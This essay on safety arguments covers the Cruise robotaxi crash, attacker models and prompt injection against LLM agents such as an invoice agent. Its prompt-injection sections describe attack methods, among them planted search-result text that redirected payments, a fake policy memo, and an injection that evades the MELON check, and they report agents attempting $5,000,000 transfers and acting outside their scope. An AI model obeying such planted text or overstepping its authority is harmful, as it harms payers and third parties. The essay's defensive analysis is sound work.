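On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco moments after a human driver had hit her. Cruise (2024) later filed reports of two investigations with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautions that the Exponent analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, used both reports to reconstruct a timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

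The taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against her signal, crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at almost 19 mph.

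The evidence doesn't clearly support Cruise's statement that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. But Koopman, citing Exponent's calculations, writes that the taxi would have missed her if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

She was about 6.6 metres ahead of the taxi, which was moving at 18.4 mph and needed about 4.2 metres to stop with braking of 8 m/s². By a rough calculation, that left less than 0.3 seconds to recognise her and apply the brakes. Exponent says that most human drivers respond to an obvious hazard within 1.5 seconds. A careful human would therefore almost certainly have hit her from that point, though a computer might just have stopped in time.

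The taxi's earlier driving is harder to defend. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane when it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and Koopman thinks the taxi may have broken it. The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian showed a possible collision almost two seconds before it happened, but the planning software checked only whether either would obstruct the taxi. Exponent accepts that this lack of anticipation contributed to the accident.

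Cruise staff had called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event, and someone used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Few engineers would have written down this exact sequence in advance, but the ordinary assumption that someone stranded in traffic may run back was reason enough to slow down. Koopman points out that the pedestrian might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the taxi's lane. IEEE's overview lists a study in which people crossing illegally reached 4.6 m/s, fast enough to cross a three-metre lane in about two-thirds of a second. If the taxi had been doing 10 mph when she landed 6.6 metres ahead, it would have had about 1.2 seconds to react.

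The bounds would also have had to change as events unfolded, as IEEE 3321 recommends. A pedestrian walking steadily out of a lane will probably keep going. That is much less certain once she has stopped in front of moving traffic, and after a car has hit her, limits based on how people walk no longer apply. The taxi's software lost track of her for much of the last two seconds, though its cameras had recorded the first impact. By then, a better assumption about pedestrians would have helped only if the software had also kept tracking her.

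Cruise's best defence, that another driver started the accident, does not apply to what the taxi did next. It stopped on top of the pedestrian, moved off again less than a tenth of a second later, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't detect this because of an error in its map. The taxi stopped when it detected a wheel slipping, and might otherwise have gone as far as 100 feet.

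By this point the pedestrian was trapped, and the safe action was to stay still until somebody had looked. That didn't depend on any assumption about the Nissan, the signal or her choices. The comparison with a human driver counts against Cruise here, because Exponent says an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. RSS doesn't excuse the taxi either, since its fifth rule requires a driver to avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another. Pulling over was a fallback meant to reduce risk, but it caused further harm to a third party.

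Cruise's managers then focused on telling the public that the Nissan's driver was to blame. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to Cruise's filing. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they set out to mislead anyone, but they relied on a video to show officials the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

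### What keeps the assumptions credible

Assumptions about other road users are best supported when they rest on physical limits. Tyre grip limits most cars' braking to roughly 10 m/s² on a dry road, whatever the driver intends. Setting B close to that limit adds only about five metres to the gap in the worked example, which seems worthwhile. Physical limits are less useful for pedestrians, who can change direction almost at once. IEEE's overview includes a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. A taxi that allowed for this at every kerb would hardly move, so its designers have to rely on what people usually do.

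Traffic law makes behaviour more predictable by settling who should give way. Most people follow it most of the time, but it doesn't physically limit what they can do. In the Cruise case, the police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for breaking traffic law.

Local custom settles much of what the law leaves open, such as how small a gap a driver may pull into. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. A company that moves its taxis to a new city should therefore recheck its figures, even if the roads and weather are similar. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes measuring how well other road users can anticipate an automated car, alongside the assumptions that the car makes about them. This is sensible because a taxi that brakes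 for no visible reason makes the driver behind it harder to predict.

Companies can test all these assumptions against large records of real traffic. Cruise's chief executive called the San Francisco collision "extremely rare", and it was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. An event that happens once in five million miles would happen about 54 times in the 270 million miles that Waymo's fleet has driven. Companies should therefore treat more events as foreseeable as their fleets grow.

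Records of other people's behaviour also stay useful longer than a car's own test results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing an automated car causes a thousand times fewer deaths per hour than human drivers would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. A record of how hard human drivers brake stays valid after such a change, unless the new software leads them to drive differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this might happen, since a new version can behave oddly and confuse the people around the car.

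Nearly all the people in these records had their own reasons to avoid a crash. A driver who brakes hard risks being hit from behind, and a pedestrian who steps into traffic risks serious injury or death. Their past behaviour is therefore a good guide to how careless road users will behave, but a poor one to how people will behave if they want the car to fail.

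## Careless and adversarial parties in a safety argument

International bank account numbers include two check digits, calculated from the rest of the number, that catch any single wrong digit and let through only about one random number in 97. A company can count how often its suppliers mistype a number and estimate how many wrong payments to expect. But a thief who emails the company a new account number passes the check every time, because the account is real.

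A clerk's typing errors don't depend on how a company checks the numbers entered, so past errors are a fair sample of future ones. A thief studies the check and chooses a number it will accept. If the company adds a second check, it can measure how many more of the clerk's errors it catches, but the thief will start looking for something both checks miss. A safety argument can therefore assign a frequency to careless behaviour. The number of past successful attacks mostly reflects how hard people have tried so far, and a good record can end as soon as someone finds a method that works.

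### Safety, security and harm to other people

Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for using scoring schemes for software vulnerabilities to measure harm to people, because those schemes rate weaknesses in the system.

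An attacker who uses an agent to harm somebody else crosses that line. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. In one test, a user asked an agent to write the agenda for a children's flag-football camp, and GPT-Red controlled one of the agent's web search results. GPT-Red planted text there that led GPT-5.1 to add an instruction to send all registration fees to a stranger's bank account. The parents would have borne the direct loss, not the user. GPT-Red also got an agent that runs a vending machine business to cancel another customer's order.

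Khlaaf's distinction still describes two directions of harm in these cases, but it is a poor way to divide the work. A security team that guards only the company's own data and money could approve the football agenda, and a safety team that considers only honest mistakes would never test for it. Khlaaf suggests treating a threat as a kind of hazard, so that security findings feed into the safety assessment, which is clearly the better arrangement for third parties.

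The probability of a failure is hard to estimate when third parties can cause it. Khlaaf's framework rates each risk by its severity and probability, and an "occasional" hazard, for example, has a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Khlaaf explains that such figures suit hardware better than software. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions cause them until somebody changes the design. With careless parties, the failure rate depends on how often people happen to create those conditions, but an adversary who has discovered the conditions can create them at will.

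### Foreseeable mistakes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Unlike the IEEE standard for driving, the Act doesn't tie foreseeability to a rate of occurrence. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring and probably doesn't cover an ordinary invoice agent, but the agent's operator can still use the definition to look for mistakes.

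Suppose a supplier's clerk fills in an old invoice template that contains a sister company's bank details. The account number is valid, so the check digits don't catch the error, and the invoice agent pays the wrong firm. This hardly counts as misuse under the Act's definition, because the company used the agent as intended and the supplier only sent an email. The mistake fits better under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, particularly those that come from interacting with people or other systems. The definition of misuse does cover a finance team that lets the agent approve changes to bank details, against its instructions, because it has been right all month.

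The words about other AI systems matter in this example because the supplier may use an agent too. A careful invoice agent notices that the account is new and writes to the supplier to check it. The supplier's invoicing agent looks up the answer in the same faulty template and confirms the account. The company now has a wrong account number and a written confirmation of it. A confirmation is useful only if it comes from a separate source, and two agents exchanging emails may not have one.

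The company can estimate how often this happens. If it checks 5,000 past invoices and finds 15 with the wrong bank details, the rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17% to 0.49%. At 20,000 invoices a year, it should expect around 60 with wrong details, and plausibly anywhere from 34 to 99. If its other checks catch nine in ten, about six wrong payments a year remain. The company can probably recover most of these, and a manager can decide whether that is acceptable.

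Such an estimate is reliable only if suppliers keep making mistakes at about the same rate, which is less certain with AI counterparties. Clerks make mistakes more or less independently, but suppliers that use the same AI invoicing product could all start making the same mistake on the day its vendor updates it. A safety case that relies on a measured error rate should therefore specify when the company will measure it again.

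The Act deals with attackers separately. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This division is sensible because foreseeability gives little guidance about adversaries. Nobody can list in advance what a thief will write to the invoice agent, even though it is foreseeable that a thief will write to it.

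### From a frequency to an attacker model

Security engineers usually replace the missing frequency with an attacker model, which describes an attacker's access, skill, resources and aims. The claim then changes from "this happens less than once in 10,000 invoices" to "nobody with these means can make this happen".

For the invoice agent, the company might assume attackers who can email the invoice address, publish web pages and read the agent's replies. They may have taken over one supplier's mailbox, but they can't log in to the company's own systems. They want money and will work for several weeks to get it. They also know which language model the agent uses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, those who see its output and the probabilities behind it, and those who see only the output. A company that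 builds its agent on a freely downloadable model has to assume that attackers can inspect the model's internal workings, since anyone can download it.

An attacker model is still an assumption. If an attacker is more capable than the model assumes, the safety claim no longer applies, however good the evidence for it. Two older fields have formal ways to write down such assumptions, but they differ on who may write them.

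The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The vendor's security specification lists the threats that the product counters and the assumptions about its environment, such as locked rooms, trained administrators and trusted connections. Evaluators accept those assumptions without testing them, but the standard forbids assumptions about the product itself, because the evaluation is meant to establish how the product behaves. This rule would also be good for AI agents. A company could assume that its finance staff lock their screens, but not that its agent ignores instructions in invoices.

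The standard also makes the attacker's strength explicit. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. An attack on the invoice agent that took a proficient person a week would score one point for the time and three for the expertise. It would score no more points if it needed only public information, an ordinary laptop and unlimited access to the inbox. Its total of four would make it "basic", the weakest class of attack, which covers anything below ten points.

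This approach is risky because a vendor can exclude the hardest part of the problem by assumption. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 under requirements written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". Those requirements assumed that any other system the computer communicated with was under the same management. A buyer who connected the computer to the internet broke that assumption, although the certificate remained genuine.

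In nuclear security, the state, not the operator, decides which adversaries a plant must be protected against. Under International Atomic Energy Agency guidance, the state is responsible for defining a design basis threat, which describes the outsiders and insiders that the plant's protection must be able to defeat. The American version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, but details such as the number of attackers are secret. Operators have to show in mock assaults that their guards can defend the plant.

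The state also accepts responsibility for threats beyond that line. American rules don't require a plant to be designed against attacks by an enemy of the United States. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission left deliberate airliner crashes out of the design basis threat because it considered active defence against them the job of the armed forces and other federal agencies, though it still expected plants to prepare for the resulting fires. Critics can dispute where the commission drew the line, but someone is responsible for the threats on each side of it.

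A company with an invoice agent has no such agreement. If its attacker model excludes hackers working for a foreign government, no one else becomes responsible for their attacks, and the loss stays with whoever suffers it. The company can still borrow both ideas. Someone other than the vendor should write or at least approve the attacker model, and the safety case should name who deals with attacks the model excludes, whether that is an insurer, the bank or the company itself.

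### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the most important attack on LLM agents. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides an agent's input into three parts: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and data such as emails, web pages and tool results. The model should follow the first two and treat the data only as information. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text into the data, and the model follows that text as an instruction.

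The attack works because all three parts reach the model as text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to rank the developer's instructions first, the user's second and the data last, but the model has to apply that ranking by judgement. Damianakis and Psounis cite research that found models internally represent planted text as the user's words if it is written in the user's style, even when markers identify it as data. They also report a growing view that developers can contain the weakness but are unlikely ever to eliminate it.

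A successful injection need not look like an attack. One that Nasr and colleagues used against a commercial-style filter resembled an office memo. It said that a new company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file, and the agent deleted the file. GPT-Red developed a subtler method in which the planted text imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's conclusion as its own. Either could reach the invoice agent as a line of small print under "Payment terms".

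A single incident can also involve both careless and adversarial parties. An honest supplier may forward a document without knowing that someone has planted instructions in it. The company can therefore infer very little about the attachment from the supplier's good record.

### Tests of current agents

Testing a defence only against a fixed list of known attacks can make it look much better than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences relied on prompting. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks from a public benchmark succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept rewriting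 its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the search.

One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the data, and raises the alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. The automated search beat it in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked. The rate rose to 95% once the attacker knew, because the planted text could tell the agent not to carry out the attack if it was only writing a summary. On a selected set of scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

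*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. Instructions planted in data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite Opus's low rate, participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

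Developers have since trained their models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, and its targets against each other, then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could reliably break OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, but its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in scenarios from the later competition. This is real progress, although OpenAI ran the test itself and GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, though some of those failures may be scoring errors.

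The newest results are from Damianakis and Psounis in November 2026. Their program has one model write an attack for each of 132 known ways of constructing an injection, then rework the failures, for up to 529 attempts per scenario. It succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in 6 of 97 scenarios, compared with 4 for a single stock attack. With the same number of attempts, it succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model, in 42.9% of scenarios, while a rival attacker with prior training reached 84.1%. They didn't test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

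Success rates rise again when the attacker controls more than one document. In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an automated attacker alter an agent's files, tools, memory and plans over several rounds. Across 15 agent programs and five models, the attacker succeeded 85.0% of the time, including 88.5% against GPT-5.5 and 59.2% against Claude Opus 4.8. The agent typically took another 37 actions between reading the altered material and doing something unsafe, so a test that stopped after a few steps would have missed the failure. The average success rate in Feng, Lin and colleagues' *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) was 93.9%, but the attacker could also write the user's messages, which a fraudulent supplier normally can't do.

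Another AI agent can be a more dangerous adversary than a document. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) turned one agent in a team against the others in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. The hostile agent got the others to take harmful actions in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, and was much more effective than planted text. A supplier's agent would have less influence than a trusted agent on the same team, but unlike a web page, it can hold a conversation.

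| Test | Target | Attacker's means | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 defences | Adapts to each defence | Above 90% for most |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 464 people, about 272,000 attempts in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Trained AI attacker that can query the target | Below 4% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | 15 agent programs with five models | Alters files, tools, memory and plans | 85.0% of cases |
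| Damianakis and Psounis | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Up to 529 attempts per scenario | 6 of 97 scenarios |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because some give the share of attempts that succeeded and others the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. They also mostly measure the model or agent without the other defences a company might put around it. Khlaaf points out that in ordinary cybersecurity, "red teaming" tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack. A company that noticed the first twenty suspicious invoices and blocked the sender would do better than these figures suggest.

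### What a clean test supports

Suppose the company hires testers who send its invoice agent 3,000 attacks, and none succeeds. If each attack had the same probability p of working, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 0.1%. When no attack succeeds, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attacks.

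A rate of 0.1% sounds small, but an attacker can try more than once. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This is the worst figure that the 3,000 tests don't rule out, not a prediction, because the true rate may be far below 0.1% or even zero. To show with the same confidence that 1,000 attempts have at most a 1% chance of producing a success, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests. That is more than the total number of attempts participants made against all 13 models in the later competition.

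Real attempts are not independent, so assuming independence can either overstate or understate the chance that repeated attempts succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's attack success rates for one version of Claude Opus 4.5 used for coding, which are 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others, so after repeated failures in the same scenario, the next attempt is less likely to succeed.

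However, an attack that has worked once is much more likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. The 44 attacks in their collection that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A thief who finds one invoice that works can send it to hundreds of companies the same afternoon, so the 0.1% figure no longer describes the risk to those companies.

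Even the first attempt may have a much better than 0.1% chance of success, because that figure is an average over the attacks that the testers chose. If none of the 3,000 attacks used a certain technique, that technique could work every time without changing the test result. Damianakis and Psounis state this formally: a system is only as robust as it is against the most effective technique, so leaving techniques out of a test can make the system look more robust but never less. They cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 60% of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts. It held out in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to a single technique, faking the boundaries between turns of a conversation, so the general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

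The choice of testers can matter as much as the number of tests. None of the collected attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tested Opus with only those attacks would have recorded a perfect score for a model that other people broke in about a third of scenarios. In the same competition, one template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 versions of the template, so a test team without that person might have missed it.

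A test report needs to include who the attackers were, what they knew, which techniques they tried and whether they could adapt after each failure. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That result is still useful evidence if the testers were at least as capable as the attackers in the company's attacker model, but if they were weaker, the company has learned little about those attackers.

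### How bad a case to assume

If safety cases had to assume the worst possible attacker, probably no one could use an LLM agent that reads outside text. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large computing budgets to test whether a defence works at all, and all 12 defences failed. Requiring agents to pass that test before deployment would resemble a driving rule so strict that the car never leaves the parking lot. Companies still employ human clerks even though they also fall for false invoices.

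The comparison with clerks is fair up to a point, but anyone can buy access to the model behind an agent and rehearse an attack on it, while a fraudster has no exact copy of the clerk to practise on. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the vending machine business before it attacked the real one. Limiting how many emails a stranger may send to the invoice agent therefore restricts the final attack but not the practice.

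A better answer to the objection is that a safety case can set limits on the worst case if it has reasons for them. The computing power an attack needs is a weak reason, because Damianakis and Psounis report that each attempt in their attack on the open model takes 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor, so all 529 attempts take about five minutes. Attackers' limited access is a stronger reason. The attackers in Damianakis and Psounis's tests, and many in the other tests, knew the user's task and saw a record of what the agent did, whereas a real thief usually has to guess both. Each failed attempt on the real agent also gives the company a chance to notice the attack. These limits hold only while the company maintains them, for example by making sure the agent's replies don't reveal how it checks an invoice.

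The possible harm is often the easiest thing to limit. A company could accept a 63% chance of a successful attack if the attack would only delay a payment by a day, but not even a 0.1% chance if it could empty the company's account. Restricting what the agent can do therefore reduces how much the operator has to prove about attackers. An operator that can't restrict the harm needs much stronger evidence about the attack, and for some uses that evidence doesn't yet exist.

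The operator must count other people's losses too. A cap on payments limits the operator's own financial losses, but a hijacked agent could still write to a supplier's customers and accuse the supplier of fraud. The supplier never agreed to this risk and gets little of the benefit, so the operator shouldn't treat the harm as small just because it loses nothing itself.

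## Does the operational design domain carry over to LLM agents?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed operational design domains (ODDs) for many AI systems that don't drive. An ODD for the invoice agent might cover English-language PDF invoices under £5,000 from suppliers already in the company's records. Such a list of conditions is easy to write, but it is less clear that it can support a safety argument the way "no snow" does for a driverless taxi.

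### Two proposals

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that assessors should use ODDs for all AI systems, including general-purpose models that handle text and images. Most assessments at the time examined a model's general properties without specifying its use. Khlaaf considers this intractable for general-purpose models because they have so many possible uses, each with its own risks. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

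Khlaaf's ODD has five categories:

- The application is the field of use, such as finance or health. A model with several intended uses needs a risk assessment for each.
- Users and agents include everyone with a role in the system, from its operators to the people whose data it processes.
- The vector is the part of the system where a hazard or an attack arises, such as the training data or the interface.
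- Protected characteristics include race, age and disability.
- Assets are what the organisation needs to protect, such as data, money and computing power.

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and write an entry for each hazard they find. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. The entry lists health as the application, training data as the vector, race as the protected characteristic, and missed cancers on non-white skin as a possible effect. Assessors then rate the hazard, propose a remedy and rate the hazard again.

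This is a good way to search for hazards, but most of the categories, such as "assets", don't describe conditions that a system can be inside or outside, as a taxi can be in or out of snow. Someone still has to turn each hazard into a limit, for example by restricting the classifier to skin tones that its training data covers well. Outsiders also get little attention. A supplier might count as a data owner, but the supplier's AI agent doesn't clearly fit any category. Khlaaf does invite assessors to add categories.

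In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues define the ODD in a way that is closer to its use in driving. An agent's ODD is a certified subset, W_ODD, of the set W of all world states the agent could reach, and the agent may act within that subset. Three of the subset's five dimensions come from earlier work on ODDs. The other two, governance and social, are additions for agents that work inside institutions.

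| Dimension | What it covers | Possible entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout, obstacles, movement | None |
| Perceptual | Sensors and visibility | Attachments are readable and the business register is online |
| Contextual | Time, occupancy, access restrictions | The finance team is at work |
| Governance | Authorisation and policy zones | The supplier has a current contract |
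| Social | Restricted roles and privacy | The attachment contains no medical records |

The system estimates the current state of the world, written ŵ, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether that state is inside the ODD. If it is, a separate "autonomy envelope" determines how much freedom the agent has there:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. On a normal day, the invoice agent might schedule payments by itself and run for an hour between checkpoints. When the business register is offline, it might only draft payments and stop after each one.

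The envelope improves on a plain list because a small problem needn't shut the agent down. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three residents' rooms. It may use a badly lit corridor if it limits its speed, and a clinical procedure in one room blocks only that visit. But both the verdict and the envelope depend on the estimate ŵ. A robot estimates the state of a corridor with its own sensors, whereas the invoice agent would have to estimate much of its world from text that outsiders wrote.

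### Five conditions that make an ODD useful

The ODD works reasonably well in driving because five conditions more or less hold there:

1. The listed conditions predict how well the system performs, as ice predicts longer stopping distances.
2. The system can observe those conditions, for example with a rain sensor.
3. Neither the system nor an opponent decides whether they hold. A taxi can't stop the snow and a fraudster can't start it.
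4. Other parties' behaviour has credible limits, which tyre grip and fear of injury provide on the road but nothing comparable provides for the text of an email.
5. A safe fallback exists, such as stopping the car or leaving the invoice for a person.

Driving doesn't meet them perfectly. A learned model can fail in conditions that no human would think to list, and a road crew can close a freeway without telling the taxi company. The invoice agent falls further short of the first three.

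### Which inputs lead to failure

Some tasks are much harder for agents than others, and the difference is partly predictable before the agent starts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a program that used fixed properties of a task to predict whether a coding agent would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.841 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. AUROC is the chance that the program ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An operator could use such a program to exclude harder tasks from the ODD, though a good ranking doesn't show how reliable the agent is on the tasks that remain.

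The invoice agent needs similar evidence about emails and web pages, and studies of other agents suggest where to look. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of agents at work. Agents often substituted a plausible alternative when something was missing, and irrelevant data led them into mistakes. The invoice agent could likewise substitute a different purchase order if an invoice cites one that doesn't exist, or be misled by an email thread with last year's invoice attached.

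On websites, how the page is built also matters. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gave agents correct plans written by people, and the agents still finished only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of their actions changed nothing on the page. Newer models probably do better, but a finance manager would struggle to write an ODD in terms of how web pages respond to clicks.

The company can test suspected features by changing them one at a time in copies of old invoices. Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of invoices that match their purchase order and 8% of those that don't, and 5% of invoices don't match. Its overall error rate is

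0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35%

If the company excludes mismatched invoices from the ODD, the agent's error rate falls to 1%, and a person has to handle one invoice in 20. This is how an ODD should work, and ordinary software can detect the mismatch.

Engineers have a harder time knowing what happens between the tested cases. They can infer something about rain of 9 mm an hour from tests at 8 mm because the two conditions are close. But "pay this invoice" and "don't pay this invoice" differ by one word and have opposite meanings, while two invoices can contain the same request without sharing a sentence. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has an adequate measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle. Christensen and colleagues' method for building an ODD from data would also need such a measure, because it scores each new condition by its distance from recorded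 ones.

### Whether an agent can tell that it has left its domain

A taxi's rain sensor is separate from its driving software. Many companies instead tell an LLM what its job is and rely on the same model to refuse everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, each with instructions listing what it should and shouldn't do. The assistants ran on 20 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and six closed ones.

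Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions. The open-weight models received them in English, Chinese and Hindi. Another language model then disguised the exam questions as requests within the assistant's job. These are some of the results in English.

| Model | Accepted legitimate questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
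|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Lei and colleagues combine the columns into one score. If A is the acceptance rate and R is the average of the two refusal rates, the score is 2AR/(A + R). Qwen-3 has an R of 64.0% and scores 77.8% even though it went along with 71% of the disguised questions, so the separate figures are more useful to an operator.

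One failure also made the next more likely. After an HR assistant built on Llama-3.3 accepted one disguised question, its refusal rate for other disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. A reminder after each question to focus on the original instructions raised Llama-3.3's general score from 54% to 95%. But the same reminder made Gemma-3 (27B) refuse 63% of legitimate questions, up from 26%.

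The best closed models did well, and newer ones may do better. But the test is easier than the invoice agent's problem. An invoice from outside the ODD is harder to recognize than a disguised exam question, because it is still the kind of document the agent handles, even with no disguise to see through. The questions also called for chat answers, whereas an agent might not find out that it should stop until it has started acting.

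*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that is closer to this situation. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent stop or ask. An agent that always acts gets no pairs right, and one that acts at random gets at most a quarter. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%.

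The models did worst when their sources of evidence conflicted, averaging 28%, which is a concern for an agent whose job is largely to compare records. On tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had read it and continued in 74% of the failures. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. Newer models aren't always better at stopping. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at stopping.

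Stating the boundary clearly can make agents much less likely to cross it. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents each carried out 128 requests. Claude Code made changes outside the intended scope in 13 of them, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the request stated the scope explicitly, none of the agents did so, though zero in 128 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 2.3% for each agent.

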